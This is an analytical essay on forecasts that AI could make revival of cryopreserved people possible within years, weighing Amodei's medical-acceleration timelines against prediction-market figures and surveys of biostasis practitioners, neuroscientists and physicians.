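# Forecasts that AI will make medical revival possible within years, and the record of similar predictions

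## What revival means and what a forecast of it must state

Biostasis is the long-term preservation of a person by cold, chemical fixation or both, in the hope of later revival. Its best-known form is cryonics, in which a few organizations cool people to very low temperatures after legal death and keep them there. Revival means restoring a legally dead or preserved person to conscious life with memories and personality largely intact. Nobody has revived a person from storage, and no existing technology could.

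Supporters of cryonics used to assume a long wait for revival. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle presented cryonics as a way to carry the terminally ill to the medicine of the late 21st or 22nd century. Progress in AI has led some people to expect a far shorter wait. They reason that if AI can compress a century of medical research into a few years, patients now in storage might be revived within years or a few decades. A second group thinks revival is still decades or centuries away, and a third thinks people preserved with today's methods are already beyond recovery. These groups disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the words "death", "revival" and "by 2040" in different senses.

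### Three meanings of death

Clinical death is the stopping of heartbeat and breathing. Legal death is a declaration of death under the rules of a particular place. One often occurs without the other. For example, surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient to between 20 and 25°C and halt blood flow to the brain. The patient is then clinically dead but has not been declared dead. According to the essay *Defining Death*, the brain's measurable electrical activity stops for up to an hour during this procedure, and many patients survive with long-term memory and thinking almost unchanged.

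The practical boundary between life and death has moved as medical equipment has changed. Physicians once checked for death by feeling for a pulse, listening for breath and holding a mirror to the mouth. In 1960 a study of chest compressions reported that 70% of its 20 patients survived cardiac arrest, and over the following decades a stopped heart became a reason to start treatment. Ventilators made it possible to maintain breathing and circulation when the brain showed no apparent function, and in 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee responded with a definition of death based on the brain. American law now accepts either basis for declaring death. Maine's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1983), which follows a national model, defines a person as dead after "irreversible cessation" either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain.

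*The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* describes the physician James Bernat's distinction between an irreversible loss of function, which no known technology can restore, and a permanent one, which will not return by itself and which physicians have decided not to treat. *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation dissemination and integration with organ preservation in the USA* points out that American doctors in practice declare death on the permanent standard. In Britain, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges (2025) explicitly replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" in *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death*. The code lets staff confirm death after five minutes without circulation because by then the heart will not restart spontaneously, though a team with the right machines might still have restarted it. Legal death therefore depends on a decision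 about treatment as well as the state of the body, and we can infer rather little from it about how much of the brain's structure is left.

In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle proposed a standard that does not depend on current equipment. By this standard, a person has suffered information-theoretic death once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that recovery is impossible even in principle. Cremation is a clear example. The usual comparison is with a book. If its pages are scattered around a building, a reader cannot use it, but the text still exists until the pages are burned to dust.

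Information-theoretic death is a clear enough concept, but nobody can yet test for it, because nobody knows which structures hold memories or how much damage the surviving ones can make up for. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a survey of 22 people who work in the field, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) concede that no one knows what share of its synapses, the contacts between neurons, a brain can lose before reaching this point. They add that the loss may come in degrees, with some memories gone and others intact. Information-theoretic death can also come before legal death, because the brain of a patient on a ventilator can decompose before anyone declares the patient dead.

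Advocates of biostasis often cite the history of resuscitation, which does show that doctors have repeatedly believed a condition was irreversible when it later proved treatable. But it doesn't show where the final limit lies, and the people saved by chest compressions had brains that were still largely intact.

### Four goals that are easy to confuse

The goal of ordinary medicine and of research on aging is to cure or rejuvenate living people. The patient has a working brain and circulation, a treatment that helps only somewhat is still useful, and doctors can adjust it as they see how the patient responds.

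Resuscitation deals with people whose hearts stopped minutes or, in rare cases, hours ago. Cold can greatly extend the time in which it is possible. *Defining Death* cites two avalanche victims whom doctors resuscitated after six or seven hours under the snow, and who recovered well enough to return to work. Their brains had cooled quickly, and nobody had filled their tissues with preservatives.

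Reversible preservation means storing an organ or an animal and restoring it to normal function with existing technology. Researchers have done this with nematode worms but not with any whole mammal. They control both the preservation and the recovery, so they can change the preservation method if the recovery fails.

Reviving people who are already preserved is a different kind of problem, because their preservation can no longer be changed. Whoever attempts it must deal with the illness that killed the patient, the period without blood flow and the injuries from the preservation itself. If a laboratory perfected reversible preservation of whole mammals in 2045, that would greatly improve the prospects of people preserved afterwards. It would do much less for someone vitrified in 2015, because their brain went through an older procedure, perhaps after a delay of several hours.

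Chatbots that imitate the dead belong to none of these. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov discuss a more ambitious idea called "digital immortality", in which a future AI would reconstruct a person from the traces they left behind. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) considers a model built from a diary, which contains far less information than is needed to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never recorded, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas a working copy of the brain would either recall the memory or report that it was missing. A model built from a diary therefore does not restore the person, even if its conversation is convincing.

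### How preservation works

Cold slows chemical reactions, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen (−196°C) decay practically stops. But cooling tissue that far damages it. Tissue is mostly water, and as the water freezes, ice crystals tear and displace the cells around them.

Cryopreservation today therefore usually aims at vitrification, cooling tissue into a glass-like solid without ice crystals. A team pumps antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants through the blood vessels until the concentration is high enough to suppress ice, and then cools the body or the head. *Reading the Unreadable*, an essay sympathetic to cryonics, lists the main problems with these chemicals. At these concentrations they are toxic, they draw water out of cells so that the tissue shrinks, and the blood-brain barrier keeps them from spreading evenly. The shrinkage also makes the result hard to check, because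 it obscures the fine connections under a microscope.

Aldehyde fixation uses compounds such as glutaraldehyde to form cross-links between molecules, which lock the tissue's structure in place but also stop the tissue from functioning. Pathologists preserve specimens the same way. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015, the fixative goes in first, cryoprotectant follows over several hours, and the brain then vitrifies at −135°C. The method preserves fine structure very well in animals under laboratory conditions. No existing technology can undo the cross-links selectively, so fixation cannot lead to reversible preservation with anything like present tools. Choosing it means betting that structure is what matters and that someone will one day be able to read or rebuild it.

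The results of either method depend heavily on the first hours after cardiac arrest. McKenzie and colleagues call conditions "ideal" when a standby team starts work immediately after the declaration of death, typically within ten minutes of cardiac arrest. Without such a team, the delay can be hours or days. Even ideal conditions are worse than those for a laboratory animal, because in practice the law makes the team wait for the patient to die.

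### Three proposed routes back

Cell repair would mend the preserved body in place. In the most detailed version, by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, machines would first clear the blood vessels and line them with a transport system. Sensors inside the vessels would map the surrounding tissue down to features of about 100 nanometers, roughly a thousandth the width of a hair. A computer would plan the repairs, and tiny robots would carry them out as the body warmed, replacing damaged molecules and removing harmful ones. Freitas accepts that this works only if everything essential to the person is visible at that scale. Synapses are visible, but if memories also depend on how individual molecules are arranged within a synapse, the map would miss them.

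Molecular nanotechnology, meaning proposed machines that could build or repair matter molecule by molecule, would go further. The machines would take the brain apart layer by layer, record where each molecule was, and then either build a corrected copy from new material or put the original atoms back in repaired positions. Freitas expects the second option to be slower and more expensive. The scan would be about a thousand times as detailed as one made from inside the blood vessels, and in principle the machines could also remove aldehyde cross-links. The proposal seems to break no known law of physics, but it is very far beyond anything engineers can now build.

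Whole brain emulation would run a computer model of a person's brain without repairing the original. In 2010, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth proposed embedding a fixed brain, cutting it into thin sections, scanning them with an electron microscope and using the scans to build the model. The scans would have to capture the connectome, the map of neurons and their connections. Researchers would also have to infer how each cell behaved in life from its structure, and critics object that electron microscopy records no molecular information that might help them do so. The emulated person would then need a robotic body or a virtual world. Most of the practitioners in the survey expect emulation to come first because it requires reading a brain rather than repairing one.

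Many people deny that emulation would be revival, because the computer would run a copy, a new individual with someone else's memories, while the original stayed dead. Philosophers discuss the same puzzle using a teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, and ask whether you have traveled or died. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish informational identity, the measurable similarity of two minds, from observer identity, the question of whether a person's exact copy would be that person. No experiment could settle the second question, because a faithful emulation of someone who believed in emulation would report having survived whether or not they had. In a survey of philosophers that McKenzie and colleagues quote, 40.1% called the teletransporter death and 35.2% called it survival. McKenzie and colleagues' own respondents were more favorable,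 with 73% at least leaning towards calling emulation genuine revival and 23% leaning against. The objection also applies to molecular nanotechnology if the machines build with new atoms, which people who reject only the computer version tend to overlook.

### Event, date, probability and conditions

To be checkable, a forecast must state an event, a date, a probability and any conditions attached. The event is the hardest of these to define. *Will a cryonics patient be successfully biologically revived before 2040?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, sets detailed criteria for a "yes": stable health without life support, autobiographical memories, a biological method, validation by two independent bodies, a peer-reviewed paper and six months of follow-up. Another Manifold question, *Will a human preserved through cryonics be successfully brought back to life*, has a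 deadline of 2100 and began with looser terms. When its creator ruled out mind uploads partway through, one trader called this a "huge update" and sold. Another trader noticed that reviving someone in the 2090s who had been preserved with the technology of the 2070s would count, though it would be little evidence that anyone in storage today could be revived.

Questions that differ only slightly in wording get very different answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ForkLeaf (2023) asked *Will a cryonically frozen individual be resuscitated before 2100?* The table shows the crowd's November 2025 estimate alongside its estimates for two related questions and Manifold's figure.

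| Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biological revival under the strict criteria above (Manifold) | before 2040 | 7% |
| Revival after at least a year of cryopreservation (Metaculus) | before 2050 | 2% |
| Resuscitation of a cryonically frozen person (Metaculus) | before 2100 | 6% |
| Resuscitation or emulation after more than a year of cryopreservation (Metaculus) | before 2200 | 50% |

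The last row allows another century and also counts emulation, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from each change. The top row describes a narrower event with an earlier deadline than the row below it, so its probability should be lower, but it isn't. Manifold's market was very small and the forecasts came from different crowds, so the mismatch is mostly a reason not to rely on any single figure.

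Conditions are just as easily dropped when a forecast is quoted. Metaculus also gave 2096 as the median year of the first resuscitation or upload, "if this occurs by year 2200". Its forecasters gave the event only a 50% chance of happening by 2200, so the two answers together imply roughly a 25% chance by 2096. Without the condition, the 2096 date would suggest a 50% chance by that year.

Forecasts that rest on AI combine an arrival date for powerful AI with a lag, the time from that arrival to the first revival. "Powerful AI" is a term from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of fast copies. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay of October 2024, uses the same structure for medicine in general. Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and would then need 5 to 10 years to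 deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress, so the essay puts the results "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline.

In symbols, if A is the year of arrival and L the lag, revival comes in year A + L. The chance of revival by year T is then the sum, over every possible arrival year a, of

P(A = a) × P(L ≤ T − a | A = a).

In a hypothetical example, someone thinks powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2045, and gives a 10% chance that revival will follow within twelve years. The chance of revival by 2040 is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, because AI arriving in 2045 would be too late. Two people who agree about AI can still differ by a century over revival, if one expects a lag of 8 years between AI and revival and the other expects 108. Someone who believes that current preservation methods destroy the essential information would expect today's patients never to be revived,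 however soon AI arrives.

The lag also separates forecasts about disease from forecasts about revival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that with AI's help the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Ending disease would not by itself make revival possible, as Alzheimer's disease shows. Amodei expects AI to make Alzheimer's preventable, perhaps by fairly simple means once researchers understand its cause, but warns that existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse". Reversing it would mean restoring particular connections in the brain that prevention would have kept intact. If nothing records what those connections were, even a perfect treatment would produce a healthy brain without the old memories. A preserved patient needs a cure for the fatal illness,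 and then needs a brain that has also been through dying and preservation to be repaired or copied in readable form. Amodei considers uploading a mind almost certainly possible in principle, but places it outside the 5-to-10-year window in which he expects most diseases to be defeated.

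## The case for revival within years of powerful AI

The argument for early revival has five premises. The first three are that powerful AI will arrive soon, that it will be able to do everything a biologist does, and that the discoveries that drive biology will then come perhaps ten times as fast. The other two are that enough of each preserved person survives in the stored tissue, and that reviving that person is an engineering problem the same AI can work on. Few people defend all five. The heads of AI companies argue that AI will speed up biology, but they apply this to living patients. Supporters of cryonics argue that preserved people are recoverable, and many argued this long before they expected AI to help. In 2026 a few writers combined the two arguments.

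### When powerful AI might arrive

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and his estimate has moved little since. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could be considerably further out. He pointed to the growing length of the tasks AI systems can finish. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Fortune (2026) summarized the essay as predicting AI as capable as all humans within two years, a firmer claim than Amodei made.

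In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) thought that an AI smart enough to develop its own successor could exist within two years, possibly sooner. Such an AI may matter less for medicine than it seems to. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks science benefits less once something other than intelligence is limiting research.

Both men lead companies that sell AI. Amodei concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe the benefits of their technology, and says this is one reason he wrote little about those benefits before 2024.

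### A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* counts its timeline from the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei assumes that by then millions of copies can each work at 10 to 100 times human speed, carry out tasks lasting weeks, order materials, and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He still rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, because research needs more than intelligence.

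Amodei lists five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their theories, and greater intelligence might not help them much. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, slow down work that is technically possible. Finally, intelligence cannot change the limits set by physical laws. One of his examples, "Pudding does not unstir", also describes information-theoretic death fairly well, though he was not writing about brains.

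Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, if animal experiments are too slow, it might develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish.

Many biologists doubt that AI can do so much for their field. They argue that it can analyze data but can't make bad data good. Amodei replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of system. He means a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, runs them through robots or by instructing human staff, and invents new methods of measurement, so it could produce better data as well as analyze it.

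The essay's central claim is about a small class of major discoveries, usually broad tools for measuring or changing living things. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one a year and that they arguably account for more than half of its progress. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, a technique for making neurons fire with light. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, biology could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

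His evidence comes from how past discoveries were made. A small number of scientists made most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realized that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and poorly supported, so a lack of money apparently did not hold discoveries back. Most of the discoveries did not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue such work at once. He cites AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human work on at least one narrow problem.

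Amodei's argument for a tenfold speedup in research is reasonable, but less precise than its numbers make it seem. It relies on successful discoveries, many of which seem in hindsight as if they could have come earlier. Scientists who make several major discoveries may have better laboratories and more freedom than their colleagues, as well as more talent. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and it doesn't measure how much AI has sped up research so far.

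A tenfold rate would deliver 50 years of progress in 5, or 100 years in 10. Amodei is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very skeptical of 100 years in one. These positions look inconsistent, because both imply a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. They fit together if nothing can compress part of the time. Experiments take time, so does building equipment, and researchers must repeat both until they have learned what they could not work out by reasoning. A simple way to write this is

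L = d + N / s

where N is the number of years that unaided researchers would need, s is the speed-up, d is the delay that no amount of intelligence removes, and L is the resulting lag. If d is 3 years and s is 250, then 1,000 years of progress takes 7 years, but 100 years of progress still takes more than 3.

Amodei thinks ten years is long enough even with clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Treatments with large effects move faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two would have been enough. He assumes delays of about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well, with many drugs in trials at the same time.

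This point applies well to revival, because nobody would need thousands of patients to show that a person who had been in storage was awake and could remember their childhood. By contrast, Amodei admits that if AI doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it by then.

### What Amodei includes and what he leaves out

In the essay, Amodei expects that within this window medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by perhaps 95% or more, and cure most genetic disease and most mental illness. He also expects human lifespan to double to about 150 years in the same period. He bases this mainly on the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, and on drugs that already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. He says people who live to 150 might reach longevity escape velocity,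 the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy for each year that passes, but he is unsure whether biology allows it.

Nothing in this list requires reviving anyone. Amodei's forecast excludes existing Alzheimer's damage and mind uploading. He leaves out uploading because he expects it to face technical and social obstacles "even with powerful AI", but most biostasis practitioners expect it to be the first route to revival.

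Two details qualify this. Amodei is hopeful about some kinds of structural change in the brain. He suggests that for conditions such as psychopathy, in which some brain regions may be smaller or less developed, a treatment might return the adult brain to a more flexible state in which doctors could reshape it. This still differs greatly from repair after preservation, because the patient is alive and doctors do not have to recover a particular lost pattern. He also says at the outset that he wants to avoid the "sci-fi" tone of much writing about AI, and he cites uploaded minds as one source of that tone. This may partly explain why he discusses uploading only briefly.

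### The same forecast two years later

In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that it will be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years. Counted from the post, that means 2031 to 2036. His 2024 essay gave 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, which leads to the same dates. The forecast has not moved later so far, though two years is a short time to judge it by.

Amodei also admits in the post that the promised benefits have not arrived. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he says that the claim that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché, and that most people think it deceptive. He says the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Jason Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei sees "early glimmers" of what could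 be incredible results, and notes that Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing. The admission makes Amodei a more credible witness. It also means that in August 2026 the case still rested almost entirely on what he expected AI to do in medicine, rather than on patients it had cured.

Other industry leaders agree about the direction. Hassabis added "I don't see why not" to his ten-year remark about disease. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure in about a minute, a task that could once take an entire doctorate. This is an impressive precedent, but knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug. Elon Musk responded to Amodei's remarks with "AI will do it", according to the investment platform Webull.

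The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more radical outcome than the end of disease in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He asks how soon people should want AI far beyond human ability, given that they will otherwise age and die. In his simplest case, such an AI would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, and keep it there. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. Bostrom assumes this rejuvenation in his model and does not try to show that it would happen. It would also apply only to people who are alive when the AI arrives.

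### Extending the argument to preserved people

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks that if AI could rejuvenate the living, it might also revive preserved people, at least those whose brains are in good condition. He is a committed advocate, whose book *The Future Loves You* argues for abolishing death. The Cryonics Society describes his August 2026 essay, *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*, as speculative commentary. The essay mainly argues that preservation would give dying people a chance of reaching future medicine, so society would feel less pressure to rush dangerous AI in search of cures.

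The essay also argues that it is odd to expect AI to gain god-like power over biology yet regard a well-preserved brain as beyond saving. Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks uploading a well-preserved person with AI's help would be considerably easier than reversing aging in a living body. Amodei ranks them in the opposite order, placing a doubled lifespan inside his forecast window and uploading outside it.

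Each ranking has some support. A preserved brain does not change while researchers study it, so they could work from a single scan for years and correct a faulty model as they learned more. A treatment for aging must work while the body keeps functioning. But research on aging has already had partial success in animals, such as the longer-lived rats, and nobody has uploaded a mammal. For a forecast about the next 10 or 15 years, that record favors Amodei's order.

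Aurelia Song, who founded the brain-preservation company Nectome, writes in *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive* that a neuroscientist asked about uploading would probably put it 100 years away. If unaided science needed 100 years, a tenfold speed-up and a fixed delay of 3 years would put revival 13 years after powerful AI, or in 2041 if powerful AI arrived in 2028. If unaided science needed 300 years, the lag would be 33 years and the date 2061. So if the tenfold speed-up applies, even a very pessimistic view of neuroscience can allow for revival within the lifetime of many people now alive.

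Amodei's figure may not fully apply to revival. It depends on discoveries that many copies of an AI can pursue in parallel, and he doubts progress could be faster partly because some steps depend on others. Revival looks like a long sequence of steps. Researchers would have to scan a whole human brain in enough detail, learn to infer how its cells behaved, build or repair the brain, and test the method on animals before trying it on a person. Some of this work could overlap, but much of it would have to wait for earlier results.

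All of these dates also assume that there is still someone to recover. Song argues that there is. Patients cooled for surgery keep their long-term memories even though their brains' electrical activity stops, so Song reasons that the memories must be stored in something more durable, which he identifies as the synapses. Synapses often double or halve in size during learning. In a 2015 experiment, researchers labeled the synapses that changed as a memory formed and then reset only those, which erased that memory but left others learned shortly before and after it. Chemical fixation locks synapses in place, so Song concludes that it preserves the person.

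The experiments are good evidence that synapses matter for memory, but they do not show that someone could work out what a synapse did from its fixed remains. People at Nectome do not fully agree about how much detail is necessary. One of the company's 2026 essays, *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, explains that they try to preserve more than they expect anyone to need.

Outside opinion is more doubtful but not dismissive. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), by McKenzie and colleagues, reports a survey of 334 American physicians, who were asked how likely it was that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information for revival. The median answer was 25.5%, and 47% of the physicians found the idea somewhat or very implausible. The Cryonics Society presents the result as a 25% "chance of eventual revival",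 which is a stronger claim because the information could survive without anyone ever being able to revive the person.

The last premise, that revival is then an engineering problem, goes back to Ralph Merkle. In *Will Cryonics Work?* he argues that we should judge the prospects of preserved people by what the laws of physics allow, because future doctors will not be limited to today's tools. This is the right test of whether revival is possible, but it can't be used to predict when revival will happen. The claim that it will happen soon depends on the forecasts about AI.

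Supporters also cite cases in which people stored material before anyone knew how to use it. Song cites the San Diego Frozen Zoo, which Kurt Benirschke started in 1975 to keep cells from endangered animals, before anyone had cloned a mammal. Another essay about Nectome, *Those who make history*, cites the Apollo Moon rocks, in which scientists detected water in 2008 with instruments that did not exist when astronauts collected them. *Reading the Unreadable* compares preserved brains to the scrolls that Vesuvius burned and buried, which researchers have begun to read with scanners and AI.

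These are good reasons to keep things that might be useful later, but they are weaker as evidence for early revival. The zoo's founder already knew that frozen cells could live again, because scientists had thawed working sperm in 1949, and the readers of the scrolls knew what Greek letters look like. Nobody has comparable knowledge about preserved brains. The zoo's samples were also first used only after about 50 years, and the Moon rocks after more than 35.

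### How few people give a date

Even people who expect AI to transform medicine within a decade rarely give an explicit near-term date for revival. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has published dated forecasts for decades, but mainly about extending the lives of people who are still alive. In the 2026 essays, Max Harms comes closest to giving a date for revival. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone.

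Harms visited Nectome's laboratory in Oregon in March 2026 and described the company the following month in *Nectome: All That I Know*. The essay discloses that Harms has been a cryonics enthusiast throughout adulthood, wants Nectome to succeed, and bought two of its $20,000 discount cards, each of which covers a full preservation after ten years. Harms writes that by 2046 "perhaps we'll have the technology needed" for revival.

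Nectome liked the essay and hired Harms to write more. In the first paid piece, Harms suggests that if superintelligent AI arrives within the next couple of decades, preserved people should perhaps expect rescue "closer to 2050 than 2350". The later year is close to 2364, when three people wake from cryopreservation in an episode of *Star Trek*. The phrase is better read as rejecting a three-century wait than as predicting revival in 2050, since any date before 2200 would literally fit it.

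Neither remark comes with a probability, and both depend on several conditions. Harms thinks AI may well destroy humanity, in which case the preserved would die with everyone else. Revival also depends on the condition of the brain, and Harms gives only a 15% chance that the typical cryonics client's brain received enough cryoprotectant in the regions that matter most. The hope of early rescue is therefore mainly for people with much better preservation. According to the first essay, Harms cannot forecast more than a few years ahead and doubts that anyone else can.

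The companies that preserve people are even vaguer about timing. Song's essay gives no date for revival, although one reader replied that a first digital revival in the 2100s would not be surprising. Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, said only "sometime in the future" in a magazine report that Giulio Prisco (2026) reposted as *Huge leap for brain preservation*. The European provider Tomorrow.bio offers to keep its customers "for however long it takes".

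## The case that revival is decades or centuries away

Many people who think revival is possible also think it is a long way off. This has been the usual view among supporters of cryonics, and people can hold it without doubting physics or AI. Revival needs several technologies that barely exist. Some of them would have few other uses, and all of them would have to work on animals before anyone tried them on a person. People who expect early revival rarely give dates, but several groups of specialists and forecasters have estimated how long the longer wait would be.

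### What would have to exist first

*Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) sets out a plan for reviving the patients of Alcor, one of the main cryonics organizations. Merkle writes as if looking back from the year they woke up, which he gives only as "20xx". Read literally, that date puts revival before 2100, whereas in 1992 he still allowed that it might take 22nd-century medicine.

In Merkle's plan, inventing the equipment would take longer than using it. A dense array of probes, developed from those in today's scanning probe microscopes, would record every atom in a brain while working through it at about a millimeter a day, finishing in roughly 100 days. Repairing a brain in place would also need "cryobots", robots about two thousandths of a millimeter wide that could tunnel through blood vessels at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

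Merkle expects ordinary medicine to develop tiny robots for living patients, but he doubts that mainstream companies would adapt them to work in deep-frozen tissue. Supporters of cryonics would probably have to start that work themselves, and he admits it is unclear how they could raise outside money before a first success. Someone would also have to test the procedure on human subjects before using it on patients. Merkle thinks the only ethical way to do this involves extensive computer simulation and brain emulation, which researchers would also have to develop. Revival could therefore be delayed even if medicine for living patients advanced very quickly.

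*Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, an essay by a brain preservation researcher, says that to prove today's patients can never be revived, a critic would have to show either that current techniques fail to preserve the important information or that nobody can or will ever build the technology to use it. This is a fair account of the burden of proof, but it puts no limit on the wait, since the argument holds equally well whether the technology arrives in 2040 or 2400.

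### What people in the field expect

McKenzie and colleagues asked biostasis practitioners when they expected certain milestones to be reached. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. About three-quarters of the respondents did research, and 59% had spent at least ten years in the field. For each milestone, respondents chose the period by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening, and the period by which they were 90% confident it would happen.

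The survey respondents were fairly hopeful about isolated brains. Sixty percent gave even odds that by 2040 someone would publish a case of a mammal's brain recovering from cryopreservation with more than an hour of lifelike electrical activity. Whole animals are harder to preserve because every vital organ has to survive the same procedure, and tissues differ in how they absorb cryoprotectants, how much of these toxic chemicals they tolerate, and how easily they form ice. Eleven of 20 respondents gave even odds of reversibly cryopreserving a whole laboratory animal by the 2040–2050 window. Half of the respondents would be 90% confident of this only after 2100, or never.

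The dates for humans were later still. Fifteen of 19 respondents gave even odds by the 2070–2100 window, but only a minority gave even odds within the next 25 years. Fourteen of 20 would be 90% confident only after 2100, if ever.

All of these dates are for reversible preservation, so they apply to people preserved with some future method. People already in storage might have to wait longer, because their preservation did more damage. They might also be revived sooner through emulation, which most respondents expected to be the first method of revival, but McKenzie and colleagues did not ask when that would happen.

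Survey respondents estimated how likely each method was ever to be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. The mean answers were 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for molecular nanotechnology and 23% for cell repair. These figures are high for something nobody has come close to doing, but the conditions were generous. Respondents had to imagine a future in which every method that could ever become practical was ready to develop and biostasis organizations had kept their patients safely in storage. They also had to ignore the possibility that humanity would not last that long. One revival would be enough, so the answer could depend entirely on the best-preserved patient in the world. There was also no deadline, so a first revival in 3000 would count as much as one in 2035.

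The same people were more cautious about their own prospects. Imagining that they died within the month, they gave a mean chance of 38% that even ideal preservation would fail to keep the essential information. They also estimated the risks of the wait for revival, giving mean chances of 33% that the organization storing them would fail, 32% that humans would go extinct, and 26% that nobody would ever develop a method of revival even if one was possible in theory. McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying these figures together, because the risks are closely related.

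Outsiders are more pessimistic about the organizations' survival. On the Metaculus question *Will the Cryonics Institute go bankrupt before any of their patients are revived?* (2021), 43 forecasters gave an 83% chance of bankruptcy coming first. Bankruptcy would not necessarily end the patients' storage, since another provider might take them over, but it is a much greater risk for a plan that needs a century of care than for one that needs fifteen years.

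Everyone who answered the practitioner survey had chosen to work in biostasis. McKenzie and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that preserve people, found them through their own professional networks and the speakers' list of a biostasis conference. They say they expect practitioners to be more optimistic than other scientists. That optimism is a good reason to distrust the 62%, but it makes the late dates more persuasive, because even people who badly want reversible human preservation mostly expect to wait more than 25 years for it.

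The incentives are somewhat mixed, because a researcher who depends on grants has some reason to describe a goal as reachable but unfinished. The sample is also so small that one changed answer would move most results by about five percentage points. The October 2025 estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first cryogenically frozen large mammal be revived?* (2024) was 2080, some decades after the practitioners' date for a laboratory animal. However, only 17 people had answered, and a large mammal is harder to revive than a mouse.

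### Neuroscientists and physicians

Two larger surveys asked people outside the field. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie emailed more than 4,000 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 and received 312 responses. Of these, 33 came from specialists in engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 from people listed in the programs of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Zeleznikow-Johnston campaigns for brain preservation and Emil Kendziorra runs a company that sells it, so they are hardly neutral. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it should not have attracted cryonics enthusiasts. The larger weakness is that more than 90% of those invited did not respond.

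About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strength. They did not agree on how much finer detail someone would need to record to read a memory. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that an animal's brain successfully preserved with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories.

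The median was 40% for a more demanding task, building an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behavior. It rose to 62% if researchers also had detailed recordings of the same animal's brain cells made while it was alive. Nobody made such recordings of the people now in storage, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them.

The neuroscientists were more divided than the medians suggest. Their answers to the question about decoding memories clustered around 10% and 75%. Engram specialists were less hopeful than the conference group, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the sample included so few specialists that this gap could easily be due to chance.

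Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when someone would first emulate a worm brain, a mouse brain and a human brain. The table shows the median answers at three levels of confidence.

| First whole brain emulation of a | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| nematode worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

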